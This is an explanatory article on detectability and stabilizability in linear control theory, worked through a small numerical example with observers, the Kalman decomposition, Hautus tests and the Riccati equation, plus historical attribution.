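# Detectability and stabilizability: correcting a system without observing all of its states

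## States, modes and feedback

Detectability and stabilizability are two conditions from control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering a machine or process while it runs. They bear on whether a corrector, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a person at a control desk, must see everything inside a system to correct it, since it nearly always has too few instruments to do so. In the 1960s, control theorists showed that a corrector need not see everything in a linear system, where effects add up and twice the push gives twice the response, provided a condition is met. That condition is easiest to follow in a small system with actual numbers.

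Rudolf Kalman set out most of the vocabulary in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960). The *state* of a system is the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict what the system will do from then on, given its future inputs. In a mechanical system these are typically positions and velocities. In an electrical circuit they are the currents in the inductors and the charges on the capacitors (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017, *Kalman on dynamics and control*). The *inputs* are the quantities that the corrector can change, such as the positions of a car's accelerator and steering wheel, and the *outputs* are those it can measure directly, such as the car's speed. Much of the state is usually not measured directly. *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) describes outputs as many-to-one functions of the state, so two quite different states can give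 the same reading.

If time runs in steps, a linear system whose rules stay the same takes the form

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

where $x(t)$ is the list of state variables at step $t$, $u(t)$ the inputs and $y(t)$ the outputs. The matrix $A$ describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, $B$ how the inputs enter, and $C$ which combinations of state variables the instruments pick up.

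With the inputs at zero, each step multiplies the state by $A$. Certain patterns of the state keep their shape and only change in size, each by its own fixed factor (its eigenvalue). These patterns are the *modes*, and apart from some degenerate cases every motion of the system is a sum of them. A mode with a factor of 0.5 halves at each step and soon becomes negligible. A mode with a factor of 1.2 grows by a fifth at each step without limit. A mode with a factor of exactly 1 stays constant, and it also counts as unstable because it never dies out.

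*Feedback* means that the corrector chooses each input from the measurements so far, instead of following a schedule fixed in advance. The corrected system has its own modes and factors, and the goal is to bring all of those factors below 1 in size.

### An example with one hidden variable

Take a system with three state variables and one input:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1(t+1) &= 1.2\,x_1(t) + u(t)\\
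x_2(t+1) &= x_1(t) + 0.5\,x_2(t)\\
h(t+1) &= 0.5\,x_1(t) + 0.9\,h(t)
\end{aligned}$$

The corrector measures only $x_2$. For example, $x_1$ could describe a self-accelerating reaction, $x_2$ the temperature at the only thermometer, and $h$ the temperature of a wall with no sensor. All three are deviations from normal, so the target is zero.

Suppose the reaction starts one unit too high and nobody intervenes. The table shows two runs that differ only in the starting value of $h$.

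| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (the reading) | $h$, starting at 0 | $h$, starting at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 9.15 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.29 | 1.67 | 8.96 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.87 | 2.36 | 8.92 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 8.84 | 9.74 | 13.23 |

$x_1$ doubles about every four steps and is near 1,470 by step 40. The thermometer reading is the same in both runs because $h$ appears only in its own equation, so it never affects $x_1$, $x_2$ or the thermometer.

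In the last two columns, $h$ rises in both runs only because $x_1$ keeps driving it up. The gap between the columns, which is the part of $h$ that can never be determined from the readings, shrinks by a tenth at each step (10, 9, 8.1, 7.29) and falls below 0.1 after 44 steps. The system's three modes are multiplied by 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at each step. The 0.5 mode is a disturbance in $x_2$ alone, and the 0.9 mode is a disturbance in $h$ alone. The 1.2 mode involves all three variables. For example, (21, 30, 35) becomes (25.2, 36, 42) after one step, with each variable a fifth larger.

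Suppose the corrector uses a crude rule and subtracts a quarter of each reading, $u(t) = -0.25\,x_2(t)$. From the same start, the reading climbs to 2.04 at step 3, falls through zero around step 8, reaches −1.08 at step 11, and keeps swinging, each swing about half the size of the one before. $x_1$ dies out with it. Nothing then drives $h$, which decays at its own rate. All three variables settle, even though the corrector never has the value of $h$.

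A rule of this form works when the strength of the correction is any fraction between 0.1 and 0.4. Below 0.1, the correction is too weak to overcome the growth of $x_1$. Above 0.4, the rule overcorrects because $x_2$ lags behind $x_1$, and the swings grow instead of shrinking.

### Observability and controllability

Controllability and observability, which are stronger properties than stabilizability and detectability, came first. In his 1968 lectures, Kalman says he worked out the mathematical definition of controllability in early 1959, in course notes at Johns Hopkins University, and presented it in Mexico City that September and in Moscow in June 1960. The chapter *Controllability and Observability* in the textbook *Control System Design* dates the ideas to the mid-1950s. Kalman's chronology is more convincing because he admits an earlier error. In a 1957 paper, he had tried to prove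 that systems are almost always controllable, when he should have treated controllability as an assumption that a given system may or may not meet.

The textbook chapter also explains why these ideas were needed. Engineers had tried to stabilize unstable systems by cancellation. To balance an inverted pendulum, for instance, a designer would place a filter between the command and the pendulum, and tune it so that the tendency to fall dropped out of the formula linking command to measured position. They knew the tuning could never be perfect, but Kalman showed that even perfect tuning would fail. The formula then describes a stable system, but the falling mode remains and the command no longer affects it, so the slightest initial tilt brings the pendulum down.

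Kalman's definitions make such lost connections precise. A system is completely *controllable* if, from every state, some sequence of inputs brings it to zero in finite time. It is completely *observable* if a finite run of outputs determines the exact value of every combination of state variables, and hence the whole state. Gilbert (1963) concluded that a system that is not observable has modes, or patterns of behaviour, that no one can determine from the available outputs.

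Both properties can be checked by arithmetic. In the example, with no input, the first three readings in terms of the starting values are $x_2$, $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $1.7x_1 + 0.25x_2$. The first two are enough to recover $x_1$ and $x_2$, but $h$ has a coefficient of zero in these and all later readings, so the system is not observable. A single unit push on the input changes $(x_1, x_2, h)$ by (1, 0, 0) after one step, (1.2, 1, 0.5) after two and (1.44, 1.7, 1.05) after three. These changes are linearly independent (the determinant is 0.2), so three suitable pushes can take the system to any state, which makes it controllable. However, the three pushes that would bring $h$ to zero depend on its starting value, which the corrector cannot find out.

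Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that every linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the inputs affect each part and whether that part affects the outputs. He also proved that how the outputs respond to the inputs identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. In the example, even every possible experiment using only the input and the thermometer would give a two-variable model that predicts the reading perfectly but omits $h$.

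### Why correction needs less

Full observability requires the corrector to recover $h$, which the crude rule above did not need to do. Full controllability is also too demanding. The textbook chapter's definition requires that the inputs be able to take the system from any state to any other in finite time, and the chapter stresses that the words "any" and "finite" are essential. A part of the system that no input can reach, but which shrinks by a tenth at each step, never gets to zero in finite time. It therefore makes the system uncontrollable, although it is no obstacle to steadying the system.

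Kalman's early theorems nevertheless assumed the strong properties. In the 1960 paper he proved that optimal regulation has a solution if and only if the system is completely controllable. He scored a correction by adding up squared errors over all future steps, with a weight $\mu^k$ on step $k$. The "only if" holds because he required a finite total for every value of $\mu$, including values that make late errors count more and more. For example, if an unreachable part has a factor of 0.9, its squared error is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. If the weights grow by a factor of 1.3 at each step, the weighted error grows by about 5% per step and the total is infinite. With constant weights the total is finite, so this part no longer rules out a solution. Bernhard and Deschamps restate Kalman's constant-weight theorem in continuous time and add in two footnotes that weaker conditions are enough.

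The weaker conditions concern only the modes that do not die out on their own. In the textbook chapter's example of a hidden part that fails them, a mass has a sensor for its velocity but none for its position. Velocity feedback can stop the mass but leave it indefinitely ten metres from where it should be. The position error is a hidden mode with a factor of exactly 1, so it does not die out, unlike the hidden part of $h$.

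A corrector that uses only the measurements can make every mode of a linear system die out if and only if every unstable mode shows in the outputs (detectability) and the inputs can move every unstable mode (stabilizability). Both halves of this general result appear in Wonham (1967), *On pole assignment in multi-input controllable linear systems*.

That describes only what happens eventually, which can take a long time. The crude rule needs about eight steps for each half-swing. A better rule would bring $x_1$ and $x_2$ to rest sooner, but no rule based on the thermometer can speed up the decay of the hidden part of $h$, which shrinks by a tenth at each step.

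The result also doesn't determine where the system should settle. Kalman assumed that the desired state is always zero, which is harmless in the mathematics but a large assumption elsewhere. Someone has to decide, outside the theory, which state counts as zero. If they choose badly, feedback will hold the system at the wrong state just as firmly as at the right one.

It also does not guarantee that the trip is safe. Kalman noted in the same paper that with a bounded input the corrector can recover the unstable part only from a bounded set of starting points. Suppose the input in the example can never exceed 1 in size. At $x_1 = 5$ the strongest possible correction gives $1.2 \times 5 - 1 = 5$, so the reaction stays where it is. From 5.1 it goes to 5.12, then to 5.144, and no allowed input can bring it back, even though the system passes every test of controllability. The hidden variable can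 also reach a dangerous level. Under the crude rule, $h$ rises to 2.05 at step 5 and is still 1.44 at step 8, when the thermometer is practically back at zero. If the wall cracks when $h$ reaches 2, it cracks while the correction is going to plan, and the thermometer readings are the same as if it had held.

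## Testing whether the visible and reachable parts are enough

Someone who knows the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ can calculate whether a corrector can stabilize the system. Modes whose factor is below 1 in magnitude don't affect the answer, because they die out on their own. Every other mode must both show up in the sensor readings and respond to the controls.

In the example, striking out the decaying modes leaves only the mode with factor 1.2. The sensor check uses this mode's pattern, (21, 30, 35) for $(x_1, x_2, h)$. The thermometer measures $x_2$, so it reads 30, and the check passes because any nonzero reading is enough.

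The control check instead uses a weighted sum of the state variables for each factor. At every step, the system multiplies this sum by the factor, and only the inputs add anything to it. For 1.2 the sum is $x_1$, because no other state variable appears in the equation for $x_1$. For 0.5 it is $x_1 - 0.7x_2$, and for 0.9 it is $5x_1 - 3h$. A mode passes if the inputs affect its sum. Here the input adds directly to $x_1$, so the growing mode passes this check too.

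### The formal conditions

Write $v$ for a pattern, so that $Av = \lambda v$, and $w$ for the row of weights in a sum, so that $wA = \lambda w$. A system is *detectable* if no pattern with $|\lambda| \ge 1$ has $Cv = 0$. It is *stabilizable* if no row of weights with $|\lambda| \ge 1$ has $wB = 0$. The Hautus test puts the same conditions as ranks, the rank of a matrix being its number of independent rows or columns. For a system with $n$ state variables:

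$$\text{detectable:}\quad \operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\lambda I - A\\ C\end{bmatrix} = n \qquad\qquad \text{stabilizable:}\quad \operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\lambda I - A & B\end{bmatrix} = n$$

for every real or complex $\lambda$ with $|\lambda| \ge 1$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank on the left falls below $n$ exactly when some nonzero $v$ makes both $(\lambda I - A)v$ and $Cv$ zero, which is what a growing pattern with a zero reading would do. Only the system's own factors need checking, because for any other $\lambda$ the block $\lambda I - A$ already has rank $n$.

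If the rank condition holds for every $\lambda$, including those with $|\lambda| < 1$, the system is observable (left) or controllable (right). *2019 Linear System Lecture 3* (2019), a set of slides from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), lists this version for controllability alongside the older test, which checks the rank of the matrix formed by placing $B, AB, A^2B$ and so on side by side. In continuous time, the condition $|\lambda| \ge 1$ becomes $\operatorname{Re}(\lambda) \ge 0$.

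For the example, the left-hand matrix at the factors 1.2 and 0.9 is

$$\lambda = 1.2:\ \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&0.7&0\\-0.5&0&0.3\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix} \qquad \lambda = 0.9:\ \begin{bmatrix}-0.3&0&0\\-1&0.4&0\\-0.5&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The Hautus matrix has rank 3 at 1.2. At 0.9, the column for $h$ is all zeros and the rank is 2. The older observability test stacks $C$, $CA$ and $CA^2$, whose rows are the coefficients of the first three readings. The column for $h$ is zero there too, so the rank is again 2 and the example is not observable. It is still detectable, because the only mode that fails has a factor of 0.9, which is below 1, so the detectability test does not check it. The stacked matrix shows only that one dimension is missing, while the Hautus test also identifies the mode, whose factor determines whether the example is detectable.

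Suppose a second reaction, also with factor 1.2, shares the same valve. Each reaction on its own passes the control check, but the difference between them grows by a fifth at every step whatever the valve does, because the valve pushes both equally. When modes share a factor, every combination of them is also a pattern and needs checking. The rank test checks all the combinations at once. For the two reactions, $\lambda I - A$ is zero at 1.2 and the column $B = (1, 1)$ has rank 1, where 2 is needed. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, gave a pair of identical systems as an example of this. For most of the paper he assumed that all the factors differ, so that a mode fails only if its row in the transformed input matrix, or its column in the output matrix, is entirely zero.

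### Two small changes that fail the test

If we change the 0.9 in the equation for $h$ to 1.1, the thermometer still reads zero on a disturbance in $h$ alone, but the disturbance now grows. At $\lambda = 1.1$ the rank is 2, so the system is not detectable. The stacked matrix of $C$, $CA$ and $CA^2$ is unchanged, and so is every reading the thermometer would ever give. Whether the hidden mode's factor is 0.9 or 1.1 therefore has to be learned from another source, such as knowledge of how the wall is built.

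The control check still passes in this version, since the input moves $x_1$ and $x_1$ moves $h$. A corrector that knew the exact starting value of $h$ could calculate a sequence of pushes that brings $h$ to zero. But an error of 0.01 in that starting value would grow by a tenth at each step and exceed 1 at step 49.

Now put 0.9 back and move the control from $x_1$ to $x_2$, as if the corrector could cool the thermometer but not the reaction:

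$$x_1(t+1) = 1.2\,x_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = x_1(t) + 0.5\,x_2(t) + u(t)$$

The growing mode is still visible, but the input no longer enters its weighted sum, $x_1$. The first row of $[\lambda I - A\;\;B]$ at $\lambda = 1.2$ is all zeros, so the rank is 2 and the system is not stabilizable.

This failure can occur even while the thermometer reads exactly zero. The corrector can work out $x_1$ from successive readings and hold the thermometer at zero by choosing $u(t) = -x_1(t) - 0.5\,x_2(t)$. If the reaction starts one unit too high and the corrector starts at step 1, the reading is zero from step 2 onwards, but the inputs needed to keep it there are −1.44, −1.73, −2.07 and so on, growing by a fifth each step. Anyone who watched only the reading would miss the failure, because the growing inputs are the only evidence of it.

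### The four parts of a linear system

Kalman's four-part split, which textbooks call the Kalman decomposition, puts both checks into one picture. After a suitable change of variables, the state of every linear system consists of four parts, $p_1$ to $p_4$, which feed one another only in certain directions. Chen, in *Controllable and Observable Subspaces Kalman Canonical Decomposition*, gives the pattern in matrix form. Written out part by part, it is

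$$\begin{aligned}
p_1(t+1) &= A_{11}\,p_1(t) + A_{13}\,p_3(t) + B_1\,u(t)\\
p_2(t+1) &= A_{21}\,p_1(t) + A_{22}\,p_2(t) + A_{23}\,p_3(t) + A_{24}\,p_4(t) + B_2\,u(t)\\
p_3(t+1) &= A_{33}\,p_3(t)\\
p_4(t+1) &= A_{43}\,p_3(t) + A_{44}\,p_4(t)\\
y(t) &= C_1\,p_1(t) + C_3\,p_3(t)
\end{aligned}$$

The inputs enter only parts 1 and 2, and neither of these feeds parts 3 or 4, so the inputs cannot affect them. The outputs measure only parts 1 and 3, and neither receives anything from parts 2 or 4, so what happens in parts 2 and 4 never affects the outputs. There are no feedback loops between the parts, so the modes of the whole system are the modes of $A_{11}$, $A_{22}$, $A_{33}$ and $A_{44}$ combined.

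The example falls into these parts differently depending on where the input enters:

| Part | Factors, input at $x_1$ | Factors, input at $x_2$ | If a factor in this part is 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reachable and seen | 1.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | feedback can steady it |
| 2: reachable, unseen | 0.9 | none | not detectable |
| 3: seen, unreachable | none | 1.2 | not stabilizable |
| 4: unseen and unreachable | none | 0.9 | neither |

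A corrector can stabilize the system from its measurements exactly when parts 2, 3 and 4 all decay to zero on their own. Chen defines detectability and stabilizability by requiring every factor of the leftover block to have magnitude below 1.

A failed check may also point to a fault in the model. One of Chen's examples is a mass with friction, held by two springs and pushed by one force. The state variables are the velocity and the two spring forces $F_1$ and $F_2$. If the spring stiffnesses are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the quantity $k_2F_1 - k_1F_2$ never changes, whatever force is applied. It is therefore an unreachable mode that does not die out, and the system is not stabilizable. If both springs go slack at the same position, the quantity is always zero, the model has one variable too many, and the real mass is fully steerable. If they don't, the springs keep pulling against each other after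 the mass has come to rest, and no push on the mass can relieve them. The check fails in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the springs are mounted.

### Why a failed check cannot be repaired by a better rule

Suppose a mode with $|\lambda| \ge 1$ has a pattern $v$ on which the instruments read zero. The inputs can be chosen from the readings by any rule, including one that is nonlinear, uses all past readings or runs on a large computer. Suppose the system runs twice under the same rule, once from the zero state and once from $v$.

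The readings agree at the start because $Cv = 0$, so the rule issues the same input in both runs. That input adds the same amount to both states, and the gap between them goes from $v$ to $Av = \lambda v$. Since $C\lambda v = 0$ too, the next readings and inputs also agree. After $t$ steps the gap is $\lambda^t v$, which never shrinks, so at least one of the runs must fail to reach zero. (If $\lambda$ is complex, the real part of $v$ serves as the starting state, and the gap oscillates without fading.) This argument applies to any rule that chooses inputs from the readings, but it would fail if an added sensor responded to $v$.

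The other half is shorter. If $wA = \lambda w$ and $wB = 0$, then

$$w\,x(t+1) = wA\,x(t) + wB\,u(t) = \lambda\,w\,x(t)$$

for any inputs whatever. The sum $w\,x$ follows its own course, and if $|\lambda| \ge 1$ and it does not start at zero, it never gets there. Here it makes no difference how good the sensors are. The corrector could know every state variable exactly and still be unable to do anything about this one combination. Gilbert showed the same for a general feedback loop: an uncontrollable coordinate keeps its factor when someone closes the loop around it.

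### Why passing both checks is enough

Suppose the corrector knows the whole state. The system splits into a part the inputs can move and a remainder they can't. Wonham proved that if a part is controllable, the gains (the weights with which the corrector multiplies the state variables) can be chosen to give the corrected part any set of factors, as long as complex factors come in conjugate pairs. The converse also holds, so being able to choose the factors freely is equivalent to controllability. The corrector picks factors below 1 in magnitude, which makes the controlled part settle. Stabilizability means that the remainder dies out by itself. Until it does, it keeps pushing on the controlled part, but the effect of that push also dies out because the push fades and the controlled part settles.

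With one input it is easy to see why the gains exist. Set $u = -k_1x_1 - k_2x_2$ in the example. The factors of the corrected pair $(x_1, x_2)$ are then the roots of

$$z^2 - (1.7 - k_1)\,z + 0.5\,(1.2 - k_1) + k_2 = 0$$

The two gains set the two coefficients, so they can produce any pair of roots. Choosing $k_1 = 1.7$ and $k_2 = 0.25$ makes both roots zero. The proof is much harder with several inputs and real-valued gains. Wonham first closes an inner loop so that a single combined input reaches the whole system, then applies the one-input case. He built on a 1964 proof by C. E. Langenhop that allowed complex gains, and he remarked that his own proof seemed clumsy for such a simple result.

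The corrector cannot measure the whole state, so it has to estimate it. It can do this with an observer, a copy of the model that runs alongside the system and is nudged whenever its predicted reading differs from the real one. The system and the copy receive the same inputs, so the inputs cancel out of the estimation error $e$, which obeys $e(t+1) = (A - FC)\,e(t)$, where $F$ holds the strengths of the nudges. Finding a good $F$ is the same mathematical problem as finding good gains, with rows and columns exchanged, so by Wonham's theorem we can choose $F$ to give the visible part of the error any factors we like. The hidden part keeps its own factors, which detectability guarantees are all below 1, so the whole error dies out if we choose visible factors below 1 too.

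The last step is to apply the gains $K$ to the estimate instead of the true state. The state then follows $x(t+1) = (A - BK)\,x(t) + BK\,e(t)$, which is the stable corrected system plus the term $BK\,e(t)$. The error $e(t)$ goes to zero whatever the inputs are, so the state goes to zero as well.

In the example, the corrector can even skip the observer and compute $x_1$ exactly from two successive readings and its own last input, as $1.2\,[x_2(t) - 0.5\,x_2(t-1)] + u(t-1)$. If the reaction starts one unit too high and the corrector applies the gains above from step 1, $x_1$ and the thermometer both reach zero at step 3 and stay there. By then $h$ is 0.52 and shrinking by a tenth per step. In the version with 1.1, the inputs and readings are the same, but $h$ is 0.84 at step 3 and growing. It passes 10 at step 29 while the thermometer stays on target.

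### Modes that cancel on paper

Engineers before 1960 mostly described a system by its *transfer function*, a formula for the output in terms of the input, assuming everything starts at rest. Gilbert warned in 1963 that this formula describes a system fully only if the system is both controllable and observable. Otherwise, as Kalman also proved, it covers only part 1 of the decomposition. He blamed this oversight for wrong stability analyses in published work, false claims about when a stable control exists, and needlessly strict demands on compensators (filters added to improve a system's response).

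The reaction in the example shows how a mode can disappear from a transfer function. With $z$ standing for "one step later", the reaction's equation becomes $z\,x_1 = 1.2\,x_1 + u$, so its transfer function is $1/(z - 1.2)$. The growth appears in the denominator as a *pole* at 1.2. A designer might feed the commands through the filter $(z - 1.2)/(z - 0.5)$, whose numerator has a *zero* at 1.2. On paper, the product is $1/(z - 0.5)$, a system that settles quickly.

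Inside, the filter has a variable $f$ of its own, with $f(t+1) = 0.5f(t) + r(t)$ for a command $r$, and it passes on $u = r - 0.7f$. The difference between the reaction and the filter variable then obeys

$$x_1(t+1) - f(t+1) = 1.2\,\bigl(x_1(t) - f(t)\bigr)$$

and the command has dropped out. If the reaction starts 0.01 too high while $f$ is at zero, the excess is 14.7 by step 40, and no command can do anything about it. This is the failure of the inverted pendulum again, with a cancellation that is exact.

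If the same filter comes after the reaction and processes the reading, the mode becomes unobservable instead. The filter variable $g$ follows $g(t+1) = 0.5g(t) + x_1(t)$, and the display shows $x_1 - 0.7g$. With $x_1 = 7$ and $g = 10$, the display reads zero. One step later $x_1 = 8.4$ and $g = 12$, so it still reads zero, and it will at every later step. Gilbert proved that when two systems, each controllable and observable on its own, are connected in series, any uncontrollable mode comes from the second system and any unobservable mode comes from the first. Testing the components one by one is therefore not enough. For a feedback loop, he showed that it is enough to test the two systems in series, in both orders, without closing the loop.

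He also gave a safeguard that only requires counting the modes in a stability analysis. There should be at least as many as the sum of the smallest possible numbers for the subsystems. If there are fewer, at least one mode has cancelled. He wrote that most of the faulty analyses had gone unnoticed because the number of modes was underestimated. One of his examples is a two-by-two table of transfer functions that needs at least three state variables, though at first glance it seems to need two. He also drew a system with five state variables that gives the same table.

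Gilbert thought such cancellation unlikely to happen by accident. Designers usually cause it by choosing one component to cancel something in another. Much of this cancellation is harmless because the hidden mode decays. A continuous-time example of Chen's, with transfer function $(s + c_1)/((s+1)(s+2))$, is unobservable when $c_1$ is 1 or 2 but remains detectable because both modes decay. Gilbert accordingly wrote that it is often enough to keep only the unstable modes controllable and observable. These conditions are stabilizability and detectability, which he described without naming four years before Wonham's paper. He also explained that a growing mode matters even when it is connected to neither the input nor the output, because once its variables get large, couplings that the linear model neglects may take effect or the system may be physically damaged.

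Real cancellations are slightly off, and the rank test can then mislead in the other direction. If the display filter is tuned to 1.19 instead of 1.2, the display shows $x_1 - 0.69g$, which reads 0.1 when $x_1 = 7$ and $g = 10$. The rank is now full, so the system is formally detectable. But the signal is only about 1.4 percent of its proper size, and modest sensor noise would hide it from the corrector until the growth was well advanced. The rank test doesn't measure how close a system is to being undetectable.

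### Who found what

The four-part split is named after Kalman, but Gilbert shares the credit. The journal received Gilbert's manuscript on 5 July 1962 and Kalman's on 7 July, and both presented their work at the same symposium that November. Kalman wrote that Gilbert's work came before his own and was instrumental in establishing the theorem.

The Hautus test generalizes Gilbert's check for zero rows and columns, which covers the special case in which all factors differ. Many textbooks call it the Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test. Vasile Popov published it in a Romanian book in 1966, Vitold Belevitch gave it in a 1968 textbook on network theory, and Malo Hautus followed in 1969 and 1970. Zabczyk (2020), in *Stability and stabilizability*, credits the discovery to Popov and describes Hautus's papers as work on its applicability. By contrast, Kučera (1973), in *A Review of the Matrix Riccati Equation*,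 cites Hautus for the eigenvalue form of the conditions and does not list Popov or Belevitch.

The terms *stabilizable* and *detectable* trace back to Wonham. His technical report of February 1967 has only the theorem on placing the factors at will. The journal version, published that December, adds the weaker condition. Its abstract states that the mirror-image condition is equivalent to the existence of an observer, but uses neither term. Kučera uses both as established terms and cites the December 1967 paper for each, so they were in common use within six years. He credits Wonham with showing, in a 1968 paper, that the two conditions together guarantee a unique stabilizing solution to the Riccati equation, which yields optimal gains.

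## Building a correction from partial measurements

The argument that both checks are enough also gives a design that combines an observer with a feedback rule applied to the observer's estimate. For the example system, this design requires choosing three numbers.

### The observer

The estimate comes from an observer, whose theory David Luenberger developed in the 1960s. With $\hat x$ for the estimated state, the observer runs

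$$\hat x(t+1) = A\,\hat x(t) + B\,u(t) + F\,\bigl[y(t) - C\,\hat x(t)\bigr]$$

The correction is the measured output minus the predicted output, multiplied by the gain matrix $F$. The estimation error $e = x - \hat x$ then follows $e(t+1) = (A - FC)\,e(t)$, so $F$ determines how fast the observable part of the error shrinks.

The variable $h$ can wait, since neither the thermometer nor the correction involves it. For the other two variables the observer is

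$$\begin{aligned}
\hat x_1(t+1) &= 1.2\,\hat x_1(t) + u(t) + f_1\,[x_2(t) - \hat x_2(t)]\\
\hat x_2(t+1) &= \hat x_1(t) + 0.5\,\hat x_2(t) + f_2\,[x_2(t) - \hat x_2(t)]
\end{aligned}$$

and the factors of its error are the roots of

$$z^2 - (1.7 - f_2)\,z + 0.6 - 1.2f_2 + f_1 = 0$$

With both gains at zero, the roots are 1.2 and 0.5, so the error grows as fast as the reaction does. With $f_1 = 1.0$ and $f_2 = 1.3$, the equation becomes $(z - 0.2)^2 = 0$, and both roots are 0.2. If the reaction starts one unit too high and the observer starts from zero, the error in $x_1$ is 1, 1.2, 0.44, 0.13 and 0.03 at steps 0 to 4, and drops below 0.01 at step 5. It rises at first because the thermometer doesn't register the deviation until step 1, so the observer can't correct its estimate until step 2.

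The gains 1.44 and 1.7 would bring both factors to zero and remove the error in two steps, but larger gains also pass more sensor noise into the estimate. An exercise in Ratliff's course notes, *Stabilizability & Detectability*, uses a continuous-time system whose two modes both decay at rate 1. An observer whose error decays at rate 4 needs gains of 18 and 12, so a reading that is off by 0.1 pushes the two estimates away from the truth at rates of 1.8 and 1.2. Ratliff calls the states that an observer recovers "unobservable", which conflicts with the usual definition. The observer can recover $x_1$ because it is observable, even though it is unmeasured.

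### Acting on the estimate

If the corrector could read $x_1$ directly, the rule $u = -0.7\,x_1$ would change the reaction's factor from 1.2 to 0.5. It uses the same gain on the estimate, $u = -0.7\,\hat x_1$, which equals $-0.7\,x_1 + 0.7\,e_1$. The whole corrected system is then

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1(t+1) &= 0.5\,x_1(t) + 0.7\,e_1(t)\\
x_2(t+1) &= x_1(t) + 0.5\,x_2(t)\\
h(t+1) &= 0.5\,x_1(t) + 0.9\,h(t)\\
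e_1(t+1) &= 1.2\,e_1(t) - e_2(t)\\
e_2(t+1) &= e_1(t) - 0.8\,e_2(t)
\end{aligned}$$

The errors affect the reaction but are not affected by it. This one-way coupling doesn't change any factors, so the corrected system has the factors of its parts: 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three state variables, and 0.2 twice for the errors. In general, the factors of the corrected system are those of $A - BK$ together with those of $A - FC$. This is the *separation principle*, and it lets a designer choose $K$ as if the state were known, choose $F$ without considering $K$, and combine the two.

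The table shows a run that starts at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $h = 10$, with every estimate at zero. For the last column, the observer also runs the model's equation for $h$, $\hat h(t+1) = 0.5\,\hat x_1(t) + 0.9\,\hat h(t)$, which adds another factor of 0.9 to the list.

| Step | $x_1$ | Estimate of $x_1$ | Input $u$ | $x_2$ (the reading) | $h$ | Estimate of $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
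| 1 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 9.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.00 | −0.70 | 1.70 | 9.15 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.90 | −0.63 | 2.29 | 8.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.40 | 2.17 | 8.57 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.22 | 1.69 | 8.02 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 1.17 | 7.38 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 4.97 | 0.88 |

The reaction is practically at rest by step 10, without the swings of the crude rule. But the separation principle covers only the factors, and a bad estimate can push the reaction off target before the estimation error fades. If the reaction is exactly on target but the observer starts with $\hat x_1 = 1$, the corrector cools the reaction unnecessarily, and $x_1$ falls to −1.19 by step 2 before it recovers. The principle also assumes that the observer's model is right, and a design whose factors look safe can be fragile when the model is slightly off.

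The last two columns show that an estimate can converge slowly when the system is detectable but not observable. At step 10 the estimate of $x_1$ is correct to five decimal places, while the estimate of $h$ is still about 4.1 too low. A third gain $f_3$ in the equation for $\hat h$ wouldn't help, because an error in $h$ alone causes no miss in the thermometer reading. That error takes 44 steps to fall to 1 percent, against five for the error in $x_1$. If $h$ had a factor of 0.99, it would take 459 steps, and the system would still be detectable.

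### Optimal gains and the Riccati equation

The factors 0.5 and 0.2 were free choices. A designer who can assign weights to errors and effort, and who knows roughly how noisy the system is, can calculate the best gains instead.

The *quadratic regulator* gives the feedback. It minimizes the sum over all future steps of $x^{\mathsf T}Qx + u^{\mathsf T}Ru$, where $Q$ sets the price of deviations and $R$ the price of inputs. The solution is $u = -Kx$ with

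$$K = (R + B^{\mathsf T}PB)^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}PA, \qquad P = A^{\mathsf T}\bigl[P - PB\,(R + B^{\mathsf T}PB)^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}P\bigr]A + Q$$

The equation on the right is the Riccati equation, and $x^{\mathsf T}Px$ is the total future cost from state $x$. For the reaction alone, with a price of 1 on squared inputs and $q$ on squared deviations, it reduces to

$$P = \frac{1.44\,P}{1 + P} + q, \qquad K = \frac{1.2\,P}{1 + P}$$

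At $q = 0.56$ the solution is $P = 1.4$ and $K = 0.7$. The gain in the table is therefore optimal when squared deviations in $x_1$ get 0.56 times the weight of squared inputs.

Stabilizability matters here because, if the inputs can't move a growing mode that the cost counts, every plan has infinite cost and $P$ doesn't exist. For the regulator, detectability concerns what the cost counts instead of what the sensors measure. If $q = 0$, deviations add nothing to the cost, and the equation has two nonnegative solutions, $P = 0$ and $P = 0.44$. The first gives $K = 0$, which minimizes the cost because zero input has zero cost, but the reaction grows without limit. The second gives $K = 0.37$ and a stable factor of 0.83. If the cost leaves out a growing mode, the optimal controller may therefore leave that mode unstable.

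Hager and Horowitz, in *Convergence and Stability Properties of the Discrete Riccati Operator Equation*, proved that if the inputs can move every unstable mode and every unstable mode adds to the cost, the discrete-time Riccati equation has just one positive semidefinite solution (one that never assigns a negative cost). Repeated substitution converges to it at a geometric rate from any positive semidefinite starting guess, and the resulting feedback drives the state to zero. Conversely, if all of these properties hold, so do both conditions. Earlier proofs had required observability or a cost that counts every state variable.

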